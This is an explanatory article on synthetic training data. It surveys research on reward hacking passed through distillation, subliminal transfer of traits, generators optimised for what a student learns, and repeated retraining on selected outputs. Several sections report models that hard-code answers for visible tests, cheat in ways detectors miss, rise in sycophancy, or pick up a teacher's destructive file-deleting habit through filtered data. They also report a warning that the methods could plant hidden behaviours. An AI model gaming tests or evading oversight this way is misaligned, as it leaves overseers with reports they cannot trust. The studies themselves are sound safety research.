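The habit carried over from the number puzzle to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, showing them up to three of the tests and hiding the rest. An AI judge then counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder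 LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

The form of cheating changed with the task. On one HumanEval problem, which asks for a function that turns a list of numbers into a single number, Qwen3-8B's program returned 6 for one visible test input, 14 for the other and 0 for everything else. Qwen3-8B probably wasn't simply copying the o4-mini examples, since they contained only number puzzles. The percentages are approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators on only about 75% to 96% of the HumanEval solutions.

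Cheating may also spread beyond code. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to game coding tests while avoiding detection. Its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, rose by 22.5%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy.

### Cleaning the data and other remedies

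The most effective remedy in *Countdown-Code* was to remove the cheating examples before fine-tuning. When the researchers did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than under any other condition. Each answer needs an exact check only once, but such a check is easy for arithmetic and much harder for most real software.

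They also tried penalising cheating during reinforcement learning, by cutting the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If the model's honest attempts at a problem succeed with probability $s$, cheating still earns more reward on average whenever $s < 1-p$. With the smallest penalty, this is true of every problem the model solves honestly less than 75% of the time, and with the largest, only of those it solves less than 25% of the time. Larger penalties worked better, but all three kept cheating below 20% and let honest performance recover. The largest penalty also cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, still well above the original 3%.

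Telling the model not to touch the test worked badly. It suppressed cheating quickly, but a strict version of the instruction reduced honest success to zero and a milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach, in which the model is told about the loophole during training and the instruction is removed afterwards. Models cheated almost every time during training and almost never once the instruction was gone, although honest performance recovered only partly.

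Penalties and cleaning both depend on detecting the cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, every cheat alters the supplied problem or test, so a simple file comparison finds it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows what can happen when the detector is imperfect. In one environment, the flawed reward favours intensifying words, and the detector misses only "indeed". Penalising detected cases produced a model that consistently used "indeed". Across the environments, both penalties and filtering during reinforcement learning left models that cheated almost exclusively in ways the detector missed. Data from such a generator would look clean to a developer using that detector.

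### Honest answers from a model told to cheat

A student can learn to reward hack even after every visible cheat is removed from its training data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The system prompt told the model to add special cases for wrong tests if necessary, because it would earn no reward unless every test passed. With this prompt, it cheated on 28% of attempts.

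The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected ones that didn't cheat, and used an AI judge and manual checks to remove any cheating that remained. This left 146 honest solutions with their reasoning. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, using either the original system prompt or the same prompt with the encouragement to cheat removed.

Training made the model cheat less when the encouragement stayed in the prompt. When the researchers removed the encouragement, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though it had trained only on honest answers.

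The model's reasoning is a likely explanation. It mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the model noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a special case, then wrote the correct function. Such reasoning is a response to the encouragement in the prompt, so a student trained without that encouragement learns to reason this way unprompted and may act on it when given a new problem.

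The effect also depends on how often a model already cheats. After training on the same 146 solutions without the encouragement, GPT-4o cheated more than before, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. In all of these models, removing the encouragement still led to more cheating than leaving it in. The evidence that the reasoning passes on the cheating will remain indirect until someone trains a model on the programs without the reasoning, a test that a reader suggested and the researchers agreed would be valuable.

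This result is consistent with the success of cleaning in *Countdown-Code*, where o4-mini wasn't encouraged to cheat and rarely did, so few of its honest answers are likely to have contained thoughts of cheating. GPT-4o-mini, however, had been pushed towards cheating on every problem. A developer should therefore check both how the generator behaved before filtering and what the filter kept.

The method also works in reverse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if they were responses to a prompt that permits it. This stopped models from learning to write code that special-cases incorrect tests and to overwrite the functions used to evaluate the models.

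### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from a teacher model to a student through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved cats, for example, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, fine-tuned a student on the rest without the cat prompt, and asked the student for its favourite animal. In some cases, it named cats far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

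The effect can be large, but it depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences and a student from the Qwen family. They trained the student through a LoRA add-on, whose rank limits how complex a change it can make. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

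How often a student named wolves also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50% of the time was trained and tested with its default prompt. When it was tested with an empty prompt, the rate was only 13%. Another student, trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested that student only with the default prompt would miss its preference for wolves.

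Cloud's explanation requires the teacher and student to share an initialisation, meaning that both start from the same weights. For small changes, the argument is short. Suppose the teacher acquires the trait through a weight change $\Delta$, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the model's outputs on the number task with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on that task then shift by about $J\Delta$. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small step to match those outputs, with squared error as the loss, moves in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. Comparing this with the teacher's own change gives

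$$\Delta \cdot J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student can't move away from the teacher, even though the task is unrelated to the trait. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives $J'$, and $\Delta \cdot J'^\top J\Delta$ can be positive or negative. The argument applies only loosely to the cat experiment, because there a prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights.

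Several experiments found that hidden traits did not transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model on number data from each other and found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. It used a Qwen teacher that counted letters with 98% accuracy to answer ordinary instructions. Training on these answers improved a student with the same base model by 17 percentage points at counting letters. A Nemotron student trained on the teacher's answers scored 9.5%, no better than before, although direct training on counting letters raised its accuracy to 81%.

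However, students can acquire a teacher's traits without a shared initialisation, although it helps. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number sequences, varying what they had in common with their teachers. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and how large the gain was in those cases.

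| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lower rates are well above chance, but typical effects are small. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't necessary either.

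Part of the hidden signal can lie in how often the teacher uses particular numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, which suggests that it lies in their order. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number first, and some of the transfer remained. These lists kept 40% to 92% of it in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A person reading the lists would notice nothing, but counting the numbers and comparing the counts with those from an untuned model's output would reveal part of the signal.

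### Filtered data from a destructive agent

A student acquired a more worrying trait than a preference for an animal in a similar experiment with AI agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete files and accounts. They had it write 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as reading files, and discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words like "remove" or "clean". A student of the same model, trained on the remaining plans, chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

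Part of that increase came from the teacher's style rather than its habit. The teacher wrote very short plans with a single action, and a student that copies this style acts before investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions, chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time. When the models could look around before acting, the biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for this control and 6.4% for the untrained model. Most of the effect therefore remains after accounting for style.

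The results varied greatly between training runs. The three runs behind the 35.5% average gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Explicit prohibitions still mostly worked. Under nearly all conditions, destructive actions occurred in 0% to 3% of the cases where they were forbidden.

An AI auditor removed only one of the 1,200 plans it checked, and the average rate of destructive choices afterwards was still 41.8%. The filtering itself may have helped pass on the habit. The filter discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so whole types of task may have disappeared from the data. The remaining collection could therefore be biased even if each plan in it was harmless. However, larger models lost far less data to the filter and still passed on the habit, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

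### When the teacher scores the student's text

In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to combine its specialist models for V4, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. Filtering the text doesn't remove the teacher's influence, because the training signal is in the scores. When Tang and colleagues filtered all mentions of a favoured animal out of the students' text, the preference still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

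Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat the teacher as a reward model. Each token the student writes gets the advantage

$$A = \ln p_{\text{teacher}} - \ln p_{\text{student}}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the models give to that token after the text so far. In a successful run, a teacher tuned by reinforcement learning gave higher scores to correct and shorter answers. The student's accuracy on competition maths rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. It became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but the researchers found none that only the trained student could solve.

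With a different pair of models, training made once-rare bad answers the norm. The teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The table gives their results on competition maths.

| | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

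The teacher hardly ever wrote such text, so the student didn't copy this behaviour from it. But before training began, the teacher already gave its highest scores to the student's overlong, repetitive answers. The formula suggests why. The advantage, averaged over the student's possible next tokens, equals minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so it is never above zero and is highest where the two models agree. Once a line has appeared ten times, both models give another copy a high probability, so each further copy lowers the student's score very little. In ordinary reasoning, a weak student and a stronger teacher often disagree, so honest attempts get lower scores.

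Accuracy rose and the training loss converged smoothly, so a developer watching only those two measures could have missed the collapse. Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, produced a similar failure.

Cui and colleagues kept the 4-billion-parameter teacher but trained the student only on answers that ended before the length limit. The student began to degenerate as before but then recovered, and its average accuracy on four maths tests reached 13.2% instead of 10.2%, even though only about a tenth of its answers were still used for training. A student that had already had supervised fine-tuning avoided the collapse altogether, because it rarely wrote the kind of text that the teacher overrated.

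## Generators rewarded for what the student learns

Developers can measure what a student learns from a generator's text by training the student, or estimate it with less computation. Neither method directly rewards the generator for text that resembles human writing. In experiments, the generated text has sometimes stayed readable while affecting the student in a way no reader would notice, and has sometimes turned into gibberish. But if the student's score depends on human text, the reward can also pull the generated data towards human text.

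### From one score per dataset to one per example

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, April 2026) introduced the most general version, the Dataset Policy Gradient. A generator writes a dataset $D$, a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ trains a student on it, and a metric $\Phi$ scores the trained student. The generator is trained to maximise the expected score, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))]$.

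The simplest approach would use the student's score as a single reward for the whole dataset. Each reward would require a full training run and provide very little information about any one text. In the largest experiment, the student trained on 98,304 short texts at a time. If they all contributed equally and independently to the score, the correlation between one text's contribution and the total would be $1/\sqrt{98{,}304}$, or about 0.003. Thrush and colleagues say this approach could require thousands of times the resources of ordinary reinforcement learning.

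Their method gets a separate reward for every text from one training run. It multiplies each text's training loss by a weight $w_i$. All the weights equal 1, so they don't affect training, but they make it possible to calculate how the student's score would change if one text counted slightly more:

$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\,\Phi(\mathcal{A}(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

Computing this derivative, called a metagradient, requires working backwards through every step of the student's training. The derivative is the text's reward. GRPO then uses this reward to update the generator, and the student is reset to its original weights for the next round.

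The reward is easiest to interpret when the student takes just one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Its weights move from $\phi$ to $\phi' = \phi - \eta\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell(x_i)$, where $\ell(x_i)$ is the loss on text $x_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$r_i = -\eta\,\nabla\Phi(\phi')\cdot\nabla\ell(x_i)$$

A text earns a high reward if training on it moves the student's weights in a direction that raises the score. The text's content affects the reward only through this change in the weights.

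Thrush and colleagues prove that these rewards approximate the true gradient for the whole dataset when the student's learning rate is small and its batches are large. The proof assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have, and plain gradient descent. The successful experiments instead used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the effect of one text also depends on the others in the batch, which the simple formula leaves out. The evidence that the method works is therefore mainly experimental.

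### Five targets and the text they produced

In every experiment, the generator started as Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, prompted to rephrase a Wikipedia article and keep all of its content. The KL penalty was zero, so nothing in the objective kept the generator close to its starting point. The first three targets concerned the weights of GPT-2's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The researchers read a picture from these weights by assigning one colour to those that training had raised and another to those it had lowered.

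| Target | Result | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| A QR code in 441 weights | A scannable code | Wikipedia-style paraphrases |
| The number 67 in 42 weights | All 42 correct in the best run | Mostly coherent paraphrases |
| A smaller overall size of the weights | A slight reduction | Gibberish |
| Lower loss on stories in another language | A large reduction | Stories in that language |
| Lower loss on a 32-character identifier | The generator learned to write it | The identifier, then unrelated algebra |

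The QR code experiment ran only once. The first run for the number 67 came close, and a second run with different articles was perfect.

One of the articles behind the 67 data is about Timo Gottschalk, a German rally co-driver. By the end of training, the generator's version gave his date of birth and described his career in ordinary prose. Some earlier versions contained glitches such as "asMuch triumphant", but they contained no hint of a number. When the target was smaller weights, the generator turned the same article into strings like "rotation sitcom knew Glad Guests Dix rarely".

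The identifier shows how far rewards for single examples can move a generator. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits would match it about once in $10^{38}$ attempts, and it appeared in none of the generator's initial outputs. But the generator didn't have to find the whole string at once, because partial matches evidently earned enough reward to lead it there. Partway through training, it wrote an identifier made entirely of zeros, and later one that shared most of its digits with the final string.

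In the language experiments, the student's score was its loss on translated passages from LAMBADA, a test built from stories. When the target language was Spanish, the generator first replaced the encyclopedia article with an English story, then switched to Spanish. Nothing in the prompt or the articles called for a story or for Spanish.

The researchers then trained a student on 10 million tokens from each generator. Data from the generator rewarded on the student's loss lowered the student's perplexity on unseen Spanish passages from 204 to 31, compared with 18 for a student trained on real Spanish passages from the same source. Data from the untuned generator raised it to 218. The researchers also tuned a generator on a classifier's estimate of how likely its text was to be Spanish. Although this reward targeted Spanish directly, the generator ended up repeating "el año en el año", and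 its data raised the student's perplexity to 368.

One generator, tuned with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, produced text that an AI judge found wasn't in Spanish, the target language. Training on that text still cut Spanish perplexity from 204 to 54. The text may have taught the student something else that helps it predict the passages, such as the style of a story. The judge also had to pick a single label for each excerpt, so it could have missed some Spanish.

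### EpiGen and the cost to natural text

EpiGen, released in August 2026, rewards a generator when a student learns something from its text that carries over to other generated text. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, based it on epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity is low for repetitive text, which a model learns almost at once, and for random noise, which contains nothing to learn.

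The generator and the student both start as GPT-2. At each step, the generator writes 32 texts without a prompt, and the student makes ten updates on them. All the generated texts go into a buffer $\mathcal{B}$, and the reward is the improvement in the student's predictions of the buffer:

$$r_t = \sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}} \left[\ln P_t(x) - \ln P_{t-1}(x)\right]$$

Here $P_{t-1}$ and $P_t$ are the student before and after those updates. In practice, the sum covers the current batch and a sample of the older texts. Unlike the Dataset Policy Gradient, EpiGen gives one reward to the whole batch. The compute required is manageable because a batch contains only 32 texts and the student keeps its weights from one step to the next.

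The comparison included a fixed generator and two generators trained with other rewards, one for low-perplexity text and one for the student's improvement on the current batch alone. The first three columns of numbers show the student's perplexity on three collections of web text, where lower is better. The last two show the generated text's perplexity under the original GPT-2 and the share of its four-token sequences that had already occurred in the same text.

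| Source of the student's extra training | OpenWebText | SlimPajama | FineWeb | Perplexity of generated text | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 29.8 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Fixed generator | 26.6 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 63.1 | 1.6% |
| EpiGen | 27.4 | 32.6 | 39.4 | 58.2 | 0.7% |
| Reward for learning the current batch | 29.0 | 34.4 | 41.8 | 169.7 | 0.2% |
| Reward for low perplexity | 32.9 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 5.8 | 46.8% |

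For real OpenWebText, the last two figures are 25.4 and 3.4%.

All the synthetic data made the student worse at predicting human text, but how much worse depended heavily on the reward. The student's KL divergence from OpenWebText rose by 0.07 nats per token with the fixed generator, 0.10 with EpiGen, 0.16 with the current-batch reward and 0.29 with the low-perplexity reward. The fixed generator, which was not tuned, therefore caused a shift about 70% as large as EpiGen's.

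Of the two alternative rewards, the one for predictable text produced repetitive loops, and the one for progress on the current batch produced text close to noise, which left the student plenty to learn. The buffer discourages both, because learning a loop or a random string barely improves the student's predictions of other texts. At the end of training, EpiGen's samples still read like news articles and blog posts, although their content was often nonsense. In one, George Osborne, a former British finance minister, announces that Europe is divesting itself of its remittances from Russia.

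The generators ranked differently on the usefulness of their data than on its naturalness. Su and colleagues fine-tuned each student on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The average score was 73.9 without synthetic data, 76.0 with the fixed generator, 76.7 with EpiGen, 76.3 with the current-batch reward and 75.9 with the low-perplexity reward. Data in which nearly half the sequences were repeats still raised the score by two points.

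These gains are uncertain. About 80% of EpiGen's improvement came from one test of whether sentences are grammatical, and the original model's scores on that test had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across three runs. The differences between rewards are also small compared with the variation between runs. The GLUE results suggest that unnatural data can help, but they don't show that optimising the generator helped much.

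In a further experiment, the researchers put real OpenWebText into the buffer, so that the generator was rewarded when the student got better at predicting human text. The student still trained only on generated text, but its perplexity on OpenWebText fell steadily towards the original 24.7 as the share of real text in the buffer grew.

### Optimising the instructions

A milder design optimises the generator's instructions and leaves the generator itself unchanged. In *OPTIMSYN* (2026), by Fan, Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning trains a model with 8 billion parameters to read a source document and write a rubric, a list of qualities that a good question and answer about the document should have. The generator, a much larger model called Qwen3-235B, follows the rubric to write one question and answer.

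The reward estimates how useful the pair would be for training the student. It is the cosine similarity between the update that the pair would cause to the student's weights under Adam and the change in weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on a set of validation questions. Pairs that fail checks on format, triviality or safety get a fixed penalty instead. After a short warm-up of the student at the start, computing each reward requires no training run.

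Fan and colleagues found that a dataset's similarity to the real validation questions in embedding space often failed to predict how well a student trained on it would do, while similarity between the training updates produced by the dataset and by those questions did predict it. Across random subsets of the synthetic data, estimated influence explained a little over half of the variation in the trained student's accuracy.

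In medicine, the influence reward also did better than rewards based on the apparent quality of the text. Averaging the published scores on six tests gives 45.3% for the untrained student, 53.4% with the influence reward and 50.1% with the best of three quality-based rewards. However, the validation questions came from the test portion of MedQA, one of the six tests. Most of the advantage remains without MedQA, with averages of 52.3% for the influence reward and 49.7% for the quality-based reward.

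The optimised instructions stayed readable. Before training, the rubrics relied on general words such as "focus" and "short". Afterwards they more often mentioned completeness, information density and logical soundness, and they referred more closely to the source document. This design probably limits how strange the data can become, since the unchanged generator writes every pair in response to a readable request. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) also optimises prompts, to produce maths problems that target a student's weaknesses. Another language model checks the answers before the student trains on them.

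### Optimising the questions

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own answers, so the only data to generate are questions. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the student to write questions that draw useful corrections from the teacher, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

For each token in the student's answer, the reward combines two quantities. The first, $\delta$, is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student over the tokens that either model considers likely. The second, $\omega$, is the probability the teacher gives to the student's 16 likeliest tokens. The score for the token is

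$$s = \min\left(\frac{\delta}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega$$

where $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a high but typical disagreement, measured before training. Multiplying by $\omega$ gives little credit to disagreements about tokens that the student would hardly ever consider, because the distillation step updates only the student's 16 likeliest.

The reward is the sum of the scores over the answer divided by the square root of the answer's length, with a further penalty for long answers. A variety term then groups the 64 questions in a batch by shared wording and multiplies each question's reward by one minus its group's share of the batch. If 16 questions are near-copies, each loses a quarter of its reward, and if all 64 are, they earn nothing. Removing this term lowered the student's accuracy on all three competition maths tests in the comparison, by up to 6 percentage points.

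The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests. Two of the students are models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The real questions come from DAPO-17k-Math, an existing collection.

| Student | Before distillation | Questions from the untuned student | Real questions | Optimised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 1.5B | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
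| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 |

Optimised questions also had the highest average in three comparisons on programming. Questions didn't have to look difficult to score well. One optimised question asks for a simple count of arrangements in which the letters B and S stay together. The student got both this question and a more complex geometry problem from the real collection wrong, but its answer to the counting question was 38% shorter and had an average score per token about 1.5 times as high. The passage that the paper prints from the geometry answer was mostly routine algebra on which the two models agreed.

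To test whether the score predicts learning, Sun and colleagues updated a student once on each of 1,500 real questions and measured how much closer each update moved it to the teacher. This movement had a correlation of 0.75 with the question's average score, or 0.40 after adjusting for answer length and the student's success rate and uncertainty. In longer training runs on five sets of questions ranked by score, accuracy rose from 41.1% with the lowest-scoring set to 43.5% with the second-highest, then fell to 43.1% with the highest. The drop may be noise, but the result gives no reason to push the score as high as possible.

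### Useful data and natural data

How natural synthetic data looks doesn't reliably indicate what a student will learn from it. The repetitive data in the EpiGen comparison still improved GLUE scores, and text that a judge didn't recognise as Spanish improved the prediction of Spanish stories. Training on ordinary-looking paraphrases encoded a number in GPT-2's weights. These results don't show that unnatural data is generally better, since real Spanish passages taught Spanish better than the optimised ones did. *Ask to Distill* measured how well its questions taught but didn't measure how closely they resembled human ones.

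Much of the outcome seems to depend on the choice of metric. A metric based on human text rewards the generator for imitating that text, which is how encyclopedia articles became Spanish stories. Imitation isn't rewarded when the metric is based on the size of some weights, and without a KL penalty the generator also lacks the reweighting formula's pull towards the reference model.

The 67 data also pose a harder problem for anyone inspecting a dataset. In subliminal learning, a teacher's trait passes to a student as a side effect, but here the optimisation selected text for its hidden effect. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the method to plant biases or behaviours. All the tests of the 67 data trained GPT-2, the model the text was optimised for, so they don't show whether such an effect would carry over to a different student. A developer who only reads the data could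 miss the effect. Training a copy of the intended student and examining what changed would be a better check, provided the developer knows what to look for.

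## What happens when models are retrained on selected outputs again and again

If each new model learns only from people's favourite outputs of the previous one, then in theory only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could already produce will remain. Adding real data to every round limits the drift, but this is proven only for more real data than many pipelines would use. The end point also changes if users disagree, checkers make mistakes, or models train on each other's outputs. The best-documented case in a commercial product is OpenAI's trouble with goblins, though it's unclear how much of that came from retraining.

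### Picking one output out of K

Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four pictures for each request, and they can choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these chosen pictures, so later models can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this process into a mathematical model. A generator with distribution $p_t$ draws $K$ outputs, and the user picks output $x_k$ with probability

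$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward that describes the user's taste. With $K = 2$, this is the usual formula for human preferences. The next generator learns the distribution of the picks perfectly, which gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(y_1) + \dots + w(y_{K-1})}\right]$$

Here $w = e^r$, and the average is over the other $K-1$ outputs, $y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}$. One round multiplies the probability of output $x$ by $H(x)$, which cannot exceed $K$. Best-of-n sampling has the same cap.

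When $K$ is large, the sum in the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^r$, so $H(x)$ is close to $e^{r(x)}$ divided by that average. Each round then multiplies an output's weight by $e^{r}$, and $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{tr}$:

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The distribution after $t$ rounds of picking and retraining is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as tuning at $\beta = 0.1$, even though nobody trained a reward model. In the earlier example with three outputs, C, which has the highest reward (2, against 0 and 1 for the others), rises from 20% of the data to 53% after one round, 80% after two and 97% after four.

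### Where the process ends

For large $K$, the average of $e^r$ after a round equals the old average of $e^{2r}$ divided by the old average of $e^r$. Rewriting this with the variance gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] = \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]}$$

which has the same form as the covariance identity for ordinary tuning. For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

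$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^r)}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first generator can reach. The average therefore rises as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. Since it can't rise above $e^{r_*}$, the variance has to shrink to zero. If the first generator gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the process converges to the first generator's own distribution over those outputs. They keep their original proportions relative to each other, and everything else disappears.

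Reaching this end point can take a great many rounds. An output that scores 0.01 below the top eventually vanishes too, but for large $K$ its odds relative to a top output take about 69 rounds to halve. A developer who retrains five times will therefore mostly see the effects of large differences in reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited samples, a generator that fits them perfectly, and a reward that never changes. With limited samples, rare outputs can also disappear by chance, as in ordinary model collapse. The reward $r$ describes which outputs actually get picked, including any picked by mistake, so the surviving outputs may not be the best ones.

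### How much real data keeps the drift small

Now let each round's training set contain $\lambda$ parts of selected data for every part of real data:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

If the first generator matches the real data and $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that in every round

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) \le -\ln\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr)$$

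To prove this, suppose the model produces no output more than $M$ times as often as it appears in the real data. Since $H$ is at most $K$, after another round that ratio is at most $(1+\lambda K M)/(1+\lambda)$ for every output. With $M = 1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$, this expression equals $M$, so the same limit holds in every later round. The KL divergence is an average of the log of this ratio, so it can't exceed $\ln M$.

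With four options per pick and $\lambda = 0.1$, no output becomes more than 1.43 times as common as in the real data, and the divergence stays below 0.36 nats. But the guarantee only applies if selected data make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, so with four options, more than three quarters of every training set has to be real.

The threshold comes from the worst case, a rare output that is selected whenever it appears. Each round multiplies its share by about $K\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is above 1 exactly when $\lambda > 1/(K-1)$. With four options and equal parts of real and selected data, such an output would grow to about 46% of the generator's output, however rare it was at the start.

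Milder preferences cause much less drift. In the table, a tenth of the real data has a reward of 1 and the rest has a reward of 0. Users choose among four options, and the percentages show how much of the generator's output has a reward of 1.

| Round | Selected data only | Equal parts real and selected | Ten parts real, one part selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 14% | 11% |
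| 5 | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 10 | over 99% | 25% | 11% |

In the last column, the divergence from the real data levels off at about 0.0004 nats, roughly a thousandth of the bound. Even with equal parts, where the bound doesn't apply, it settles at a modest level.

The update equation also limits how rare any kind of real output can become, for any $K$ and any $\lambda$. Real data always make up $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the training set, so each kind of real output keeps at least that fraction of its natural frequency. If real and synthetic data are mixed in equal parts, a rare dialect or an unusual image style keeps at least half its natural share. Mixing in real data is therefore better at keeping rare outputs from disappearing than at keeping popular ones from spreading.

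The mixture doesn't restore the real distribution, though. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ stays above its level in the real data in every later round, unless all real outputs have the same reward.

### Retraining an image generator

Ferbach's team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. They began with a flow-matching generator trained on 50,000 of the photographs. In each round it produced 50,000 new images, and simulated users picked 2,500 of them for training. A separate image classifier supplied the reward.

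In one run, the reward was five times the classifier's estimated probability that an image shows a plane. The generator collapsed to planes within ten rounds, as the theory predicts.

Another run rewarded the classifier's confidence, using 15 times the probability of the most likely class as the reward. This reward did not favour any class explicitly, and a developer might easily use something like it to remove unclear images. Yet the class proportions became more and more unequal, and three independent runs gave similar results. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so a filter for clear images also selects for those classes.

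Small differences in confidence are enough to cause this. If every ship scored 0.02 higher in confidence than every bird, the difference in reward would be 0.3. For large $K$, each round would then multiply the ratio of ships to birds by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. After ten rounds, the ratio would be about 20 times its starting value.

When the researchers trained on two parts real data to one part selected data, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. At that ratio, the KL bound applies only when users choose between two images. The researchers kept one image in 20, which suggests that the simulated users chose from larger groups, so the generator was probably more stable than the theory guarantees.

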